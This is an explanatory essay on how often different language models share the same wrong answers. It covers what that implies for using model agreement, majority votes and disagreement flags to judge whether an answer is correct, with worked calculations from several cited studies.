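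In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) had earlier compared 37 models in the same way on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. He expressed each pair's agreement as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above chance. The lowest was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so chance can't explain the agreement.

A z-score also grows with the number of questions, so it is a poor measure of the size of an effect. In the median pair, both models were wrong on about 4,600 of the same questions. With ten options, 13 standard deviations would mean that they gave the same wrong answer on about 17% of those questions, instead of the 11% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues found a much higher rate, 42%, on what appear to be the same questions. The studies tested different models, which may account for some of the gap, but neither study explains it.

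In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, Ding used a stricter estimate of how often wrong answers would match by chance. Models tend to favour some option letters, and this alone produces matches. Ding therefore kept each model's distribution of wrong letters, shuffled the answers among the questions, and counted the matches. GPT-4.1 still matched the two smaller Claude models more often than chance, but the result for the largest, Claude Opus 4.7, was not statistically significant.

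The 87% mentioned earlier, the average rate at which failing models chose the same wrong option, comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested fifteen models on 305 four-option questions. The paper doesn't give a chance level or explain how the rate was calculated. If the rate is based on pairs of failing models, random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance level is much higher. That share is always 100% when only one model fails, and random choice would give 67% when two fail and 63% when three do.

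| Models compared | Same wrong option by chance | Same wrong option observed |
|---|---|---|
| Helm pairs (Kim and colleagues) | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face pairs (Kim and colleagues) | 13% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ding) | 31% | 67% (10 of 15) |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | 38% | 71% (10 of 14) |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (Ding) | 27% | 50% (6 of 12) |
| 15 models on Colombian law | 33% or more | 87% |

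Suppose the checking model also errs on 70% of the questions the target gets wrong, and confirms 90% of the target's right answers (both figures are invented). At the Helm rate, it will repeat 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the target's wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.42, or about 2.1, so agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 68%. At the Hugging Face rate, agreement raises it to 75%.

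### Why accurate models are more alike

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the separate effect of each characteristic. On Hugging Face, models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often when both were wrong, and a shared architecture added nearly 8 points. More accurate models also matched more often. By the Helm figures, two models from different companies match 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

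One explanation is that the best models are converging because their developers use similar data and methods. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which different models' internal representations were similar enough to translate from one to another. They suggest this as a possible mechanism but did not test it.

The pattern could also come from which questions accurate models still get wrong. For example, a test might include 20 trick questions on which every model picks the same tempting wrong option. Two weak models also both fail 80 ordinary questions by guessing, and their guesses match a third of the time. They therefore give the same wrong answer on about 47 of their 100 shared errors, or 47%. Two strong models fail the 20 trick questions but only 10 ordinary ones, and they match on about 23 of their 30 shared errors, or 77%. The strong models have a higher rate of agreement, although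 they agree on about half as many wrong answers in total.

Some of these "trick questions" are mistakes in the test. All 37 models got 160 of the questions in Bradley's data wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. In six of these seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley notes that such cases are exceptional and that most of the other keys are right. But when nearly all the models choose the same option and the key marks it wrong, that can be a good reason to check the key.

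### From multiple choice to free answers

Multiple-choice tests can show that models fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong options. They can also show which pairs of models are most alike. Like the quiz about made-up concepts, they are a poor guide to how often two models would invent the same book title, because the test supplies the wrong options.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Consensus is Not Verification* that shared knowledge can't be the only reason models agree. They gave models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35.

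The order of the options has a similar effect. Ding asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini the same 48 science questions with the options in three different orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Both models also chose D less often than the other letters, whichever answer it labeled. Asking questions without options removes this source of false agreement.

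Math problems without multiple-choice options are closer to open-ended questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that when several models failed a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. However, two models can reach the same wrong number by making the same slip, such as forgetting to count one case, and no comparable slip would lead them to the same title for a dissertation that neither has seen.

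The Colombian study also asked for free-text answers, which often cited laws and rulings. Another model checked 5,140 of these citations from a sample of 350 questions. It classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real laws or rulings that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. The study did not measure how often different models gave the same wrong citation, which would have directly tested false agreement on a detail that matters to users.

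### How many independent votes a panel is worth

The earlier formula for a group's effective size, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), comes from a short calculation. Score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let σ² be the variance of this score. If the models err independently, the variance of their average is σ²/n, so a larger panel gives a steadier result. If every pair of models has an error correlation of r, the variance is

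σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective size is the number of independent models that would give the same variance. For five models with a correlation of 0.6, it is

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4 ≈ 1.5

Five such models are worth about one and a half independent ones. Adding more can never bring the number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured these correlations for recent models. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula, 32 answers from one model count as about 1.45 independent votes, and no amount of resampling could raise that above 1.47. One answer from each of four families counts as about 1.66.

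The effective size understates how well a panel can detect errors in open-ended answers, because it depends only on whether models are wrong on the same questions, not on whether they give the same wrong answer. In the birth-year example, there might be two models that don't know the birth years of exactly the same chemists. Their error correlation would be 1 and their effective size would be 1. But if they guess independently among 40 years, they still contradict each other on 97.5% of those chemists. Comparing their answers would therefore show a reader that something is wrong in nearly all of these cases, even though taking a vote between them wouldn't help.

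### Does a vote pick better answers?

On the questions about Colombian law, the most common answer among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The paper concludes that majority voting doesn't help because the models get the same questions wrong.

This is true for a user who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged only 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who picked a model at random would, on average, have gained about ten points by using the vote instead.

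The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infers that the models collectively know the answer even when the vote is wrong. This isn't good evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15).

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had even less success with voting. They gave five open models four sets of yes-or-no questions and drew 25 answers from each model, for 125 votes per question. Two sets covered facts and common sense, one covered events after the models' training, and one had 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They tried a simple majority and four other rules, such as giving confident answers more weight. No rule consistently beat a single answer, and on the questions about later events, all the rules did about as well as random guessing.

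On the exam questions, the individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper also gives an accuracy of 5.7%, apparently for the pooled votes. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, since when voters are usually wrong, their majority is wrong even more often. But 35 questions are a small sample, and a set on which every model does worse than chance is an extreme case.

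Majorities also do poorly when the correct answer is a matter of human judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified why students had failed in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. The models' consensus scored 0.57 against the experts, no better than the best single model.

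Liu reports the most favourable results for using different models. He compared a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 with repeated answers from Qwen alone. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a vote over 32 answers from Qwen was right 43.3% of the time. A vote over one answer from each of the four models was right 70.0% of the time. Some of this gain may come from the other models being better at the problems. When Liu compared panels of equal size and average accuracy, using different models still raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or four to five problems.

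He acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the best model when the models differ greatly in ability, as happened with Colombian law. A vote is therefore most useful when the models are about equally good, or when the user can't tell which is best.

### Does disagreement point to the doubtful answers?

Someone who wants to know which answers to look up does not need the vote to be right. It is enough if errors are more common where the models disagree. Liu's panel gives separate figures for questions on which all four models agreed:

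| Test | Form of answer | Majority right, all questions | Majority right when unanimous | Share of all questions with the same wrong answer from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Open | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Open | 43.3% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA-diamond | Four options | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to ten options | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

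On MATH-500, the panel's vote was right on 95.6% of the 500 problems, and the panel was unanimous on 85%. A user who flagged the other 75 problems would have caught about 20 of the 22 wrong answers, a recall of 91%. About 27% of the flagged answers would have been wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Flagging is therefore useful here in a different way from voting, because disagreement can reveal errors that remain after the vote.

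The method did worse on MMLU-Pro. By the same calculation, flagging every question on which the models disagreed caught 74% of the errors, but 30% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Liu attributes the high rate of shared errors to the limit of ten options, which makes models that are wrong more likely to pick the same answer, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a limit of four would make that even more likely. On GPQA, he found that the unanimous errors came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

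The panel's low scores are also odd. Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model, scored 71.7% on GPQA-diamond in the Finch-Zk tests, while this whole panel reached only 37%. The panel's models may have had less room to reason, and if so, they might share errors at a different rate in normal use.

The Colombian results also support flagging, although the paper doesn't discuss it. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer had at least a 95% chance of being right. If a user had relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro and flagged every question on which the panel split, the flags would have caught at least 24 of Gemini's 29 errors. But they would have covered more than 200 of the 305 questions, and Gemini would have been right on at least 86% of those. A panel that includes weak models splits so often that its disagreement is only weak evidence that the best model is wrong.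 A few strong models would probably split less often.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that agreement between models is no evidence of truth and propose treating it as a possible sign of shared error. They suggest having models predict how others will answer and using the predictions to decide which questions need a search or a human. They did not test this. Their yes-or-no questions are also the hardest case for flagging, because any two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The proposal makes sense for questions like those from Humanity's Last Exam, where most models were wrong, but on Liu's mathematics problems it would have people check the agreed answers, which were nearly always right.

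The number of possible answers seems to matter even when all the answers come from one model. Ding used 265,000 answers that students had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions to measure how strongly a model's agreement with itself correlated with being right. The correlation was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, which has four options per question, and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The two tests differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with wrong answers varying more when more answers are possible.

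### Choosing and weighting models

The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to choose dissimilar models, but this seems to help only somewhat. In Liu's figures, going from one model family to several lowered the error correlation from 0.52 to 0.47. Brand names are also an imperfect guide to which models are dissimilar. In Bradley's data, Llama 3 70B Instruct made different errors from all the other models, but its successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, did not.

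A model that differs from the one being checked may also be weak, and a model that answers at random can't confirm anything. The best checking model is accurate on the subject and, when it is wrong, makes different mistakes from the model it checks. To find one, the user needs a set of questions with known answers to compare the models' errors and not just how often the models agree.

Weighting models by their past accuracy, as some of the systems described earlier do, does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a panel consists of the two nearly identical Llama models and one unrelated model, all equally accurate. They get equal weights, so the Llama models win nearly every vote and the third model has almost no effect. It would be better to count the two Llama models as one voter. If they then disagree with the third model, the result is a tie, and the user can correctly conclude that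 the answer is in doubt.

### Calculating with dependence

A Bayesian calculation can allow for dependence more exactly by using the chance that all the models fail together. Liu offers a simple way to estimate it. In his model, every question has its own difficulty, and a panel member answers it correctly with probability p. Across questions, p averages a and varies enough to give an error correlation of ρ. When a member is wrong, it gives the common wrong answer with probability s and some other wrong answer otherwise. For M members, the chance that all give the same wrong answer is

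s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

where E is the average over all questions. That average depends on a and ρ.

In an example with four models, each is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7), and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A model that is wrong gives the common wrong answer 90% of the time. If the errors were independent, all four models would be right on 24% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.5%, so a unanimous answer would be right 98% of the time. With the correlation, all four are right on 49.5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 8.1%, so a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time. Treating the models as independent would therefore understate the risk of error in a unanimous answer by a factor of about six.

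The result also depends on s. If wrong answers vary enough that models give the common one only half the time, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time despite the correlation. This also helps explain why open questions about exact details work best.

The model's predictions of the panel's accuracy were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points across seven tests. The largest miss was on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53% and the panel scored 43%. A user needs questions with known answers to estimate a, ρ and s, and values estimated on one subject may not hold for another.

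### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed another approach for human crowds, meant to find the truth even when most voters are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain it with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of others to do so too. The 20% who know the answer say no, but they expect 80% of people to get it wrong. The average prediction for yes is

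0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% actually say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it, although it lost the vote four to one.

The rule works only when a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong. Language models rarely met this condition in the tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, so the rule was right only 20% of the time. That is better than 5.7%, which may be why the paper's appendix describes large gains on this set. On the other sets, the rule's signal did not reliably help.

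### Testing a panel on known fakes

A user can also measure false agreement directly by inventing, say, 30 examples of the kind of thing to be checked, such as minor chemists. The user asks each model about them in separate conversations and records how often two models give the same detail. This rate estimates P(agree | fabricated), the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Repeating the test with 30 real but obscure chemists whose details are known gives an estimate of the numerator.

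If the models agree on 6 of the 30 fakes, the rate of false agreement is about 20%. If they also agree on 90% of the real chemists, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and agreement raises a probability from 50% to 82%. If they agree on none of the fakes, the rate is still unlikely to be zero. A rate as high as 9.5% would produce no false agreement in 30 trials one time in twenty, so the user can count on a ratio of at least about 9.

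The fakes have to be new and should stay off the web. Bixonimania was a good test in March 2024, before there was anything about it for chatbots to find. Today a model may recognise it from news reports about the hoax, so a correct answer would be weak evidence of how the model treats an invented disease it hasn't seen.

Fakes of this kind measure only inventions about nonexistent things. Two models could pass with no false agreements and still share a popular mistake about something real, such as naming Rosa Parks in answer to the bus-seat question. To estimate that risk, the user needs real questions on the same subject with known answers, preferably including some that people often get wrong. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend that when one model grades another, the effect of shared errors be measured separately for each pair. In their data, a grading model that relied on its own answers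 overrated less accurate models because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct.
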